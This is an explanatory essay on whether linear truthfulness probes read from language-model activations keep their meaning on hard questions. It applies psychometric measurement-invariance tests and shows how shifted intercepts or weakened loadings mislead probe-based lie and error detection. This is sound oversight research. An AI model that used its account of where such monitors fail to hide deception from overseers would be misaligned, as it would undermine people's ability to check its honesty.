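# Do truthfulness probes measure the same thing on hard questions as on easy ones?

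## What a truthfulness probe reads, and why it is trained on easy questions

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and turns them into a score for whether the sentence is true. Researchers are interested in such probes because what a model says can be unreliable. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may make errors the raters don't notice. The model's internal computations may still contain information about what is true. A probe that could recover this information would be most useful on questions people cannot check, but researchers first have to train it on statements whose answers people already know.

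### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the list for a token takes in information from the tokens before it, so if "Paris" appears before "France", the list for "France" comes to depend on "Paris" too. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, or activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every vector.

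Their simplest test item is the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." They run it through the model and record the vector at the final full stop, because only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already found experimental support for using that position. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one word, a true one placing Toronto in Canada and a false one placing Chicago there. They then replaced single vectors in the false run with the corresponding vectors from the true run. Replacements at three groups of positions shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, and one of those groups covered the statement's last word and its full stop.

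Call the copied vector x. A linear probe scores it as

s = w·x + b

where w is another list of 4,096 numbers, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a single number that shifts every score by the same amount. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

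There are two common ways of choosing w. Logistic regression passes the score through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and treats the result p as the probability that the statement is true. With labels y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, it picks the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

over the training statements, usually with a penalty on large weights. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation μ from every vector and leave b out, which comes to the same thing as setting b = −w·μ.

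The difference-in-means probe needs no optimisation. It separately averages the activations of the true training statements (μ⁺) and the false ones (μ⁻), then sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, so that b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 and a positive score counts as "true".

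As an invented example, suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and that true training statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and b = −4. If the Paris sentence yields the vector (2.8, 0.4), its score is 2 × 2.8 − 4 = 1.6, which σ turns into 0.83. If "The city of Paris is in Australia" yields (1.3, 0.9), its score is −1.4, which σ turns into 0.20. The 0.83 can be read as a probability only if about 83% of statements with that output are true. This agreement is called calibration, and Mishra and colleagues found that the raw outputs of their probes on medical answers were severely miscalibrated.

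Most studies judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two true statements score 1.6 and 0.3 and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.4, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to all four leaves it at 0.75, even though every statement then falls on the "true" side of a cut-off at zero.

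A high AUROC also doesn't show which property of the sentences the direction tracks. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to sentences like the Paris one, and from layer 4 onwards it ranks new sentences of that kind almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it ranks negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The reversal goes away only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark also saw true and false statements separate in opposite directions in early layers. They suggest that the model represents something like close association there, so that Paris goes with France whether or not the sentence contains a "not".

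The probe does not create the separation between true and false statements by itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations on statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights.

### Contrast pairs and the early claims

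The earliest of the well-known papers fitted its probe without labels. Burns and colleagues built contrast pairs: they took a yes-no question such as "Is 22+59=237?" and gave it to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which the two texts receive probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to one and stay away from a half. It does so by minimising

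(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the pairs. Before fitting, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. Over five models and ten datasets the method reached 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for asking the models directly. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so labels still helped a great deal. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, later kept the pairs and brought the labels back, joining the two activations end to end and fitting an ordinary logistic regression.

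Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labelled true or false. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result was evidence that the activations carry information about truth, but not that this information lies along a line.

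Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent truth as a linear direction in their activations. Using only plain, uncontroversial sentences, they showed that in the larger LLaMA-2 models, a probe fitted to comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") sorts Spanish–English translations into right and wrong with over 95% accuracy. They also pushed activations along the direction to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. Pushing along a difference-in-means direction, fitted to city sentences and their negations, moved LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false output on false translations 85% of the way to its output on true ones. A logistic-regression direction from the same data moved it only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. Two probes can therefore have similar accuracy without having found the same direction.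 Sentences this plain also cannot separate what is true from what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation, which matters more when nobody can check the answers.

### Three targets called truth

In this literature, "truth" can mean three things: whether a statement supplied by someone else is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is saying what it believes. Azaria and Mitchell use Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, to illustrate how a model's earlier words can lead it to place an obscure town in "the republic of Niger". If someone asks a model where Tiztoutine is and it answers "Niger", the answer is incorrect, and the sentence "Tiztoutine is in Niger" is also false when someone else supplies it. But the model is still being honest if all its related answers also put the town in Niger.

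Most of the work discussed here tries to detect whether supplied text is true. Marks and Tegmark, Poulis and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues label statements. Burns and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues mostly label answers that they themselves attach to questions. Marks and Tegmark are stricter than the rest about what can be true or false, and do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value.

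*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from before the model starts writing to predict whether its own answer will be correct. Poulis and colleagues classify work by Orgad, Azizian and Cencerrado, each with colleagues, as having the same target. Two other studies belong partly to this group. Azaria and Mitchell fitted their classifier to supplied sentences but also tested it on 245 that the model had generated, and Bao and colleagues fitted probes to statements and tested them on answers sampled from the model.

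*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by first establishing what a model believes, which it does by checking that the model's answers agree across related questions. It can then measure lying separately from error. The paper acknowledges that it is disputed whether beliefs can be attributed to language models.

Ordinary training data doesn't show whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two usually match. To separate them, Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". A probe trained on Alice's examples could be tracking either answer, and testing it on Bob's examples shows which. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. In what follows,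 the construct, meaning what a probe is intended to measure, is whether the model represents a statement as true. A "true" or "false" label is a proxy for this only to the extent that the model is right about the statement.

### Why the labels come from easy questions

A supervised probe needs labels, and people can label only what they can check. Even contrast-consistent search needs a few labels in practice, to determine which end of its direction means "true". Mallen and colleagues conclude that if people want to oversee a model more capable than they are, the probe has to learn from questions that are easy for them and then work on hard ones.

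Even expert labels for hard questions can contain many errors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that physicists who have a doctorate, or are studying for one, can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on their pattern. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and people mislabel a share ε of each, at random. The statements labelled true then have mean activation (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻, those labelled false have (1 − ε)μ⁻ + εμ⁺, and the difference-in-means probe becomes

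w = (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

At ε = 0.4, random labelling errors shrink the vector to a fifth of its length but don't change its direction, so with enough examples the probe still ranks statements the same way. However, errors on hard questions tend not to be random. Training on easy questions avoids the bias that arises when people mislabel falsehoods that look right. Those aren't a representative sample of falsehoods, so mislabelling them shifts the vector's direction towards whatever made them look right.

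Testing a probe on hard questions also requires knowing the answers, which rules out the questions that matter most. Experimenters therefore use hard questions with known answers as stand-ins. To rank questions by difficulty, Mallen and colleagues use the size of the smaller number for additions, how small the population is for cities, how few Goodreads ratings the book has for authorship, and how well a family of smaller language models performs for several text tasks. They count the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

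### Four meanings of "hard"

These stand-ins for difficulty measure several different things. A question may be hard for people, hard for the model, about a rare topic, or require many steps. The examples below, taken or adapted from the studies above, show how these meanings differ.

| Statement | Checking it, for a person | Topic | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | immediate | common | one fact |
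| Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco. | needs an atlas | rare | one fact |
| (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | a minute with a pencil | common | three operations |
| Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | easy | common | six facts and two counts |

The last two items in the table are not hard in the sense that worries people about overseeing advanced models, but Poulis and colleagues use such items as their difficult cases. They found that truth becomes linearly readable in much later layers for arithmetic and this kind of counting than for single facts. The table has no column for the model because one has to run a model to find out how hard a statement is for it; the wording alone isn't enough. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of hardness, including school grade, expert rating, question length, number of reasoning steps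 and one based on a model's own errors. The measures were diverse, but models did worse on the harder data by all of them.

The clearest comparison between people and models comes from mathematics. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reported that linear probes recover human difficulty ratings well (a rank correlation of 0.88 at best) and difficulty scores derived from language models' attempts less well (0.58), but the ratings and scores covered different sets of problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues used both kinds of measure on the same set of about 4,000 competition problems. They based human difficulty on secondary-school students' results and model difficulty on how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts. As they let OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model difficulty predicted by their probe fell from about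 0.65 to about 0.45.

Some of that fall may be noise, since the probe's predictions also became less accurate over the same range (their rank correlation with actual success dropped from 0.58 to 0.40). But the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did at every setting, which suggests that the two kinds of difficulty are different.

What counts as success for a truthfulness probe depends on whether a question is hard only for people or also for the model. If the model can answer a question that people can't, its activations contain something for the probe to detect. When the model can't answer either, the activations may contain no information about the truth, and a poor result would then reflect the model's lack of knowledge and tell us little about the probe.

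### The question in precise form

The activations that the probe scores also encode difficulty. If hard questions shift every activation by the same vector d, they shift every score by w·d, whether the statement is true or false, so AUROC on the hard questions alone does not change.

Azaria and Mitchell saw a similar shift when they moved from sentences supplied to the model to sentences it generated. Their classifier called about 70% of the generated sentences true when fewer than half were. The best cut-off, which they estimated on a held-out portion, rose from the default of 0.5 to between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer. They changed who wrote the sentences and did not test difficulty, but their result shows that the same score can mean different things on different sets of sentences.

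Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score, which measures how well the probe predicts, "has no fixed meaning". In one experiment, a probe's explained variance fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The most that any method could have explained also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the representation broke down.

So let t stand for how strongly the model represents a statement as true, and s for the score of a probe fitted to easy questions. The question is whether

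E[s | t, easy] = E[s | t, hard]  for every t

that is, whether two statements that the model represents as true to the same degree get the same score on average when one is easy for people to check and the other is hard. Nobody can observe t directly. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, and they approach it through three successive tests of what they call measurement invariance.

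## How psychologists test whether a scale measures the same thing in two groups

The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale is a questionnaire with 20 statements, such as "I felt sad" and "My sleep was restless". People rate how often each applied to them in the past week, from 0 (rarely or none of the time) to 3 (most or all of the time), and the ratings add up to a depression score. Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (*The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, 2013) pooled data from about 4,600 people in five samples and compared how men and women with similar total scores rated the statement "I had crying spells". At low scores, both sexes mostly chose 0. Among the most depressed, men mostly chose 1, while women mostly chose 2 or 3.

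Carleton and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural norms about showing emotion. Whatever the cause, a rating of 2 on the crying item indicates more severe depression in a man than in a woman, so the total score overstates women's depression relative to men's. Subtracting a point from every woman's total would not fix this, because it would lower the scores of mildly depressed women, for whom the item is hardly biased, and still leave severely depressed women's scores too high. Carleton and colleagues recommend dropping the item. Their comparison is limited because they matched people by total score, which includes the crying item and is only a proxy for depression.

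### Meredith's definition and the factor model

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition, which he credits to Mellenbergh. Let x be a person's scores, w their level of the trait and v their group. The scores are measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)  for all x, w and v

where F is the cumulative distribution function. In the depression example, this means that once we know how depressed someone is, learning their sex tells us nothing more about how they will answer.

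This is a stronger condition than the equation given earlier for a probe, which only requires scores to be equal on average. Meredith considered a definition based on averages alone and rejected it because it would allow equally able applicants to have different chances of being selected for a job or a school. Suppose two equally able applicants both have an expected score one point below the pass mark. If random error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point in the first applicant's group and two points in the second's, their chances of passing are 16% and 31%.

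Since nobody can observe w, psychologists test the definition through a model. The common factor model for group g is

x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε

Here x is the list of a person's item scores and η is the factor, a statistical variable that stands in for the trait. The loadings Λ_g give the number of points by which each item score rises when η rises by one unit. The intercepts τ_g are the expected item scores when η is zero, and the residuals ε are whatever the factor leaves unexplained. If the factor has mean κ_g and variance Φ_g in group g, and the residuals have variances Θ_g, the model predicts the means and covariances of the item scores:

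μ_g = τ_g + Λ_g κ_g
Σ_g = Λ_g Φ_g Λ_gᵀ + Θ_g

Researchers can compare both predictions with data. Invariance concerns only Λ, τ and Θ, so the groups may differ in κ and Φ without any fault in the questionnaire. For example, women may really be more depressed than men on average, or vary more in how depressed they are.

In *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) distinguish the factor η from the construct it is meant to represent. An analyst computes a factor from item scores, whereas a construct such as depression gets its meaning from a theory. Passing every test below shows only that a questionnaire has the same factor in both groups. Establishing that the factor is depression requires other evidence.

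### Four nested models

Psychologists test the model in stages, adding one set of equality constraints at a time and normally stopping at the first failure.

**Configural invariance** requires the same number of factors in both groups, with the same items loading on each, though the sizes of the loadings can differ. If "My sleep was restless" loaded on the depression factor in one group and on a separate pain factor in the other, the total scores would measure different things in the two groups and could not be compared.

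**Metric invariance**, also called weak invariance, adds the requirement that the loadings (Λ) be equal across groups. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary mathematics item given to American and Japanese students. Ignoring the residual, a student's proficiency is η = (x − τ)/λ. If both intercepts are 0 and the loading is 1.0 for the Americans and 0.5 for the Japanese, a score of 2 corresponds to a proficiency of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese student. A one-point difference in score therefore represents different amounts of proficiency in the two countries. Equal loadings give the groups a common unit. According to *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, researchers need equal loadings before they can compare the factor's variance between groups, or its relationships with other variables.

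**Scalar invariance**, or strong invariance, also requires equal intercepts (the same τ), which researchers need to compare the groups' average levels of the trait. If both loadings are 1.0 but the intercepts are 2 for the Americans and 4 for the Japanese, a score of 5 corresponds to a proficiency of 3 for the American student and 1 for the Japanese student. Differences within each country still have the right size, but comparing average scores between the countries would be misleading, because Japanese students get two extra points that have nothing to do with proficiency.

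**Strict invariance** also requires equal residual variances (the same Θ). The two applicants with unequal chances of passing show what can go wrong without it, and Meredith argues that fair selection requires it. Many psychologists consider it unnecessary for comparing group averages. They reason that if residuals are random noise, unequal residual variances only mean that the questionnaire is less reliable in one group, which the factor model already accounts for. Wu and colleagues agree with Meredith. They point out that this reasoning holds only if the residuals of different items are uncorrelated after accounting for the factor, and that residuals may contain systematic influences as well as noise.

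### How researchers run the tests

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. A researcher specifies which items load on which factor, fits the model to both groups at once, and then refits it repeatedly, each time constraining another set of parameters to be equal across the groups. Constraints can't improve the fit, so the researcher tests whether each set worsens it by more than chance would explain.

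Psychologists traditionally use the chi-square difference test. χ² is (N − 1) times the smallest possible discrepancy between the means and covariances the model predicts and those observed, where N is the number of people. If the added constraints are true, the increase in χ² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are added constraints. With five added constraints, an increase above 11.07 is significant at the 5% level.

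The result depends on sample size because χ² is the discrepancy multiplied by N − 1. Suppose requiring equal loadings in both groups increases the discrepancy by 0.005. With 1,001 people, χ² rises by 5 and the questionnaire passes, but with 10,001 people it rises by 50 and the questionnaire fails, even though the loadings differ by the same amount.

Researchers therefore also look at fit indices that depend less on sample size. Two common ones are

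CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀)
RMSEA = √[(χ² − df)/(df × (N − 1))]

where df is the model's degrees of freedom, the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, and negative differences count as zero. A perfect fit gives a CFI (comparative fit index) of 1 and an RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) of 0.

The convention that CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 comes from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who compared 20 fit indices on simulated data. The 0.015 limit on the rise in RMSEA comes from Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), which simulated unequal loadings, intercepts and residual variances. Both limits are still used, for instance in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which also notes that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.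 Meade, Johnson and Braddy's *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (2008) proposed a CFI limit of 0.002, while *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allowed 0.02. These two CFI limits differ by a factor of ten, so calling a scale "invariant" tells readers little unless the researcher also reports the size of the change.

The choice of criterion made a large difference in Wu and colleagues' analysis of real data. They used eighth-grade mathematics results from the 1999 TIMSS study, an international comparison of school achievement, to test every pairing of seven countries. Their model had one factor, mathematics proficiency, with five indicators, such as algebra and geometry. All 21 pairs passed the configural test. With the 0.01 limit on CFI, 19 pairs passed the metric test and 7 passed the scalar test. With the chi-square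 difference test, only 2 would have passed the metric test and none the scalar test.

All seven pairs that passed the scalar test were pairs of countries that Wu and colleagues had classed as culturally similar, such as Canada and the United States. None of the 12 pairs they had classed as culturally different passed. Unequal intercepts were thus much more common than unequal loadings, yet in a review from 2000 that Wu and colleagues cite, only 12% of studies had tested intercepts, while 99% had tested loadings.

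### When only some items fail

A questionnaire can fail the scalar test because of one or two items. Researchers then often settle for partial invariance, letting the parameters of those items differ between groups and keeping the rest equal. They commonly find the items with modification indices, which estimate how much χ² would fall if one constraint were lifted. The study of the French FoMO scale used this procedure but required a theoretical reason as well as a statistical one for freeing an intercept.

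The items that stay equal are called anchor items, and the estimated difference between groups depends on which items they are. Suppose that two depression items both have a loading of 1, and that men average 1.0 on each. Women average 1.2 on "I felt sad" and 1.6 on "I had crying spells". Two accounts fit these averages perfectly. If sadness is the anchor, women are 0.2 units more depressed than men, and their intercept for crying is 0.4 higher than men's. If crying is the anchor, women are 0.6 units more depressed, and their intercept for sadness is 0.4 lower than men's.

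More items help only if most of them are unbiased. If every item's intercept were higher for women in proportion to its loading, the data would look the same as if women were more depressed, and no analysis of the item scores could separate the two. The alternatives to modification indices don't remove this problem. One that Cheung (2025) lists in *Measurement Invariance*, the alignment method, chooses the factor means and variances that make the items differ as little as possible overall, so it still relies on most items being roughly comparable. A probe that gives one score per statement has no second item to serve as an anchor.

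Psychologists also test single items for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently despite having the same level of the trait. It is uniform if one group is more likely to give a higher answer by the same amount at every level of the trait, which corresponds to unequal intercepts. It is non-uniform if the difference varies with the level of the trait, which corresponds to unequal loadings.

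*State of the psychometric methods* found uniform differences between men and women for two crying items in a set of 51 depression items. The curves relating depression to the answers were equally steep for both sexes, but men needed to be more depressed than women before they gave the same answer. The crying item seems at first to be a clear non-uniform case because Carleton and colleagues found almost no difference between mildly depressed men and women and a large one between severely depressed men and women.

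These results may be less contradictory than they look. On a scale that starts at 0, a constant shift is almost invisible among people who are hardly depressed, because both sexes choose 0 anyway. It becomes visible only among people who are more depressed. Carleton and colleagues plotted ratings against total scores and judged the curves by eye, so a constant shift could explain some of the widening gap they saw.

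A biased item does not always make the whole questionnaire noticeably worse. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* found a large sex difference on "feel like crying", yet the ten-item scale distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in men (an AUROC of 0.86) and women (0.82). However, this is weak evidence that one cut-off would suit both sexes, because adding the same amount to every woman's score would not change either AUROC.

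### Do comparisons need invariance?

Some researchers think these tests demand too much. In summarizing the debate, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Christian Welzel and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that non-invariance is an overstated problem with misunderstood causes. They reason that if nearly everyone in a country answers every item near the same end of the rating scale, the answers hardly vary, so the correlations between items are weak and the estimated loadings are low. The country can then fail the metric test even if its people understand the items exactly as others do. Failure becomes most likely where countries differ most, and cross-cultural researchers want to study those differences. Welzel and colleagues would instead check whether countries' scores correlate with other measures in the way theory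 predicts.

Meuleman and colleagues replied that using such correlations already assumes the scores are comparable. Suppose people in richer countries are more likely to choose the top of any scale, whatever their opinions. Scores on a scale of liberal values would then correlate with national wealth, as a theory linking wealth to liberal values predicts, but the correlation would come from how people use rating scales.

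Welzel has a stake in the outcome because he created an index of "emancipative values" that is not invariant across countries, according to work by Sokolov cited by Didenko and colleagues. Sokolov found invariance only for the index's questions on reproductive choice. Welzel's argument about the ends of the scale is still a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people understood the items differently. But the reply seems right about his proposed substitute, correlations with outside measures. These can support using a scale for prediction, but they cannot establish that the same score means the same level in two countries.

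Didenko and colleagues make a more modest claim for their own benchmark. They found that the order of the models stayed fairly stable when they changed the topic, the model's role, the language or the sampling temperature, although absolute scores could move by more than 20% of the scale. A stable order is enough to show which model scores higher, but not to interpret any particular score.

### Personality questionnaires given to language models

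The best-known attempt to apply this framework to language models stopped before comparing loadings. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. These include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Sühr and colleagues flipped the scores on the reversed items, then subtracted their average from the average on the ordinary items. Consistent answers give a difference near 0, and the average among about a million people was near 0. A program that strongly agrees with everything gets 4. GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5.

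Factor analysis only works if respondents' answers vary, and a language model given the same prompt repeatedly gave almost the same answers. Sühr and colleagues therefore had each language model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters, each described in a few sentences. The five-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58, well below the 0.95 they regarded as acceptable. Multi-group analysis only makes sense if the factor model fits each group reasonably well by itself, so they could not carry it out.

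The factor model also fit human answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.71 on a similar questionnaire. A clearer difference appeared with a version that had three sub-factors for each trait and an extra factor for the tendency to agree. This version fit human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the fitting procedure did not reach a solution for any language model's answers.

The usual check on a questionnaire's consistency did not detect this. Cronbach's α, which is high when answers to a scale's items rise and fall together, was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. A later study by Meyer and colleagues, which Didenko and colleagues describe, suggests why. Across 56 models and 29 questionnaires, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. Models' α was high on questionnaires whose items were all worded in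 the same direction, but fell towards zero or below on those that balanced ordinary and reversed items.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites some contrary evidence, a 2023 study that found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models, but it also cites two factor analyses that found only arbitrary factors. Sühr and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that a longer questionnaire or a different model might give better results.

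Since then, several papers have called for routine invariance testing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires it whenever researchers want to interpret a difference in average scores between groups as a real difference in the trait. It requires equal intercepts, or equal thresholds between answer categories when the answers are ratings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes Cheung and Rensvold's CFI criterion in a set of checks on language models that stand in for human survey respondents.

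In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, so training a model on legal questions can raise its average considerably. They consider it absurd to say that such training would make the model more generally intelligent, and conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models trained on different data.

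*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) calls for tests of invariance across models, languages, domains and deployment settings. Testing across domains is closest to the test needed for a truthfulness probe, because it compares sets of questions put to the same model instead of the groups of people a psychologist would compare.

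## The three tests applied to a probe

With a truthfulness probe, statements take the place of the people who answer a questionnaire. The two groups are easy and hard statements, and the trait is whether the model represents a statement as true. The items can be the entries of the activation vector or the scores of several probes, because every statement has a value on each item, just as every person has a rating for each question.

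Probe researchers know which statements in their test sets are true, whereas psychologists can't directly observe a person's level of depression. Probe researchers can therefore use the truth labels in place of the trait and estimate loadings and intercepts directly, without anchor items. However, the labels are only a proxy for what the model represents.

### The measurement model

Let y be +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one. For group g (easy or hard), the factor model becomes

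x = τ_g + λ_g y + ε

λ_g is the vector from the average false activation to the average true one, and τ_g is the point halfway between them. The residual ε covers everything else that sets a statement apart, such as its topic and wording. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same equation and coding for brain recordings made under two experimental conditions.

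The probe's score is s = w·x + b. Substituting for x and averaging over statements gives

E[s | y, g] = a_g + k_g y
a_g = w·τ_g + b
k_g = w·λ_g

The loading k_g is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, and the intercept a_g is the score halfway between those averages. If y were coded as 0 and 1 instead, the intercept would be the average score of false statements and would move whenever the loading changed.

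In the earlier example with invented two-entry activations, easy true statements average (3, 1) and easy false ones (1, 1), and the difference-in-means probe is w = (2, 0) with b = −4. Halving w and b doesn't change how the probe ranks statements, and gives w = (1, 0), b = −2, a_easy = 0 and k_easy = 2. If hard true statements average (2.5, 2) and hard false ones (1.5, 0), the intercept is still 0, but the loading k_hard is 1. The loading halves even though the hard averages are further apart than the easy ones (2.24 against 2), because most of the hard separation is in the second entry, which has zero weight.

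### What each failure looks like

**Configural invariance** requires that true and false hard statements also have different activations, and that the probe scores the true ones higher on average. It fails if k_hard is near zero, so that both get about the same average score, or if k_hard is negative, so that the false ones score higher. The negated sentences that Poulis and colleagues tested had negative loadings in layers 4 to 10, where the score probably followed association instead of truth. Configural invariance seems unlikely to fail for every kind of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain truth directions that range from broadly general to domain-specific. Its linear probes generalised well across most domains but failed on two kinds of lying.

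**Metric invariance** requires k_hard = k_easy. The loading is the product of the lengths of w and λ_g and the cosine of the angle between them, so it can be lower on hard questions either because truth separates the activations less or because it separates them along a different direction.

**Scalar invariance** also requires a_hard = a_easy. If only this condition fails, the scores of all hard statements shift by w·d, as described earlier, where d = τ_hard − τ_easy. Linear probes can predict difficulty from activations, as *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so d is unlikely to be zero. If it isn't zero, the scores stay the same only if w is perpendicular to d. Training on easy statements is not particularly likely to make w perpendicular to d, because difficulty hardly varies among them.

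### A test with labels

With labelled statements from both groups, the metric and scalar tests take one regression. Let h be 0 for easy statements and 1 for hard ones, and fit

s = β₀ + β₁y + β₂h + β₃yh + e

β₀ and β₁ are the easy intercept and loading. β₂ is a_hard − a_easy, and β₃ is k_hard − k_easy. Metric invariance means β₃ = 0, and scalar invariance means that β₂ = 0 as well. In the language of single test items, a non-zero β₂ on its own is uniform differential functioning and a non-zero β₃ is the non-uniform kind.

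The easy statements must not come from the probe's training set. A probe usually separates its training statements better than others, so reusing them would inflate k_easy and make the hard loading look weak by comparison.

If each group has n true and n false statements and the scores have standard deviation σ around their averages, the standard error is 2σ/√n for β₃ and σ/√n for β₂. With n = 100 and σ = 1, these are 0.2 and 0.1, so a halved loading (β₃ = −1) would be easy to detect but a drop of 0.2 would not. With n = 10,000, even a drop of 0.05 would be significant. As with the chi-square test, the size of the coefficients, for instance as a share of k_easy, is more informative than whether they passed. The formulas also assume that the statements are independent, which is optimistic for a dataset made by putting a few hundred cities into one sentence template.

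### How AUROC depends on the loading, the intercept and the spread

Most experiments report AUROC and not these coefficients. Suppose the scores of true statements in a group follow a normal distribution with mean a + k/2, and those of false statements one with mean a − k/2, both with standard deviation σ. Draw one of each at random and subtract the false score from the true one. The difference has mean k and variance 2σ², and AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

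AUROC = Φ(k/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The intercept cancels in the subtraction. It does affect accuracy. With a cut-off c and equal numbers of true and false statements,

accuracy = ½Φ((a + k/2 − c)/σ) + ½Φ((c − a + k/2)/σ)

The probability that a statement with score s is true also depends on all three quantities, with log-odds of k(s − a)/σ². The table starts from an easy group with k = 2 and σ = 1 and changes one quantity at a time, keeping the cut-off at 0.

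| Group | a | k | σ | AUROC | Accuracy | False statements called true | Chance that a statement scoring 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 98% |
| Hard, intercept up by 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 74% | 50% | 88% |
| Hard, loading halved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 88% |
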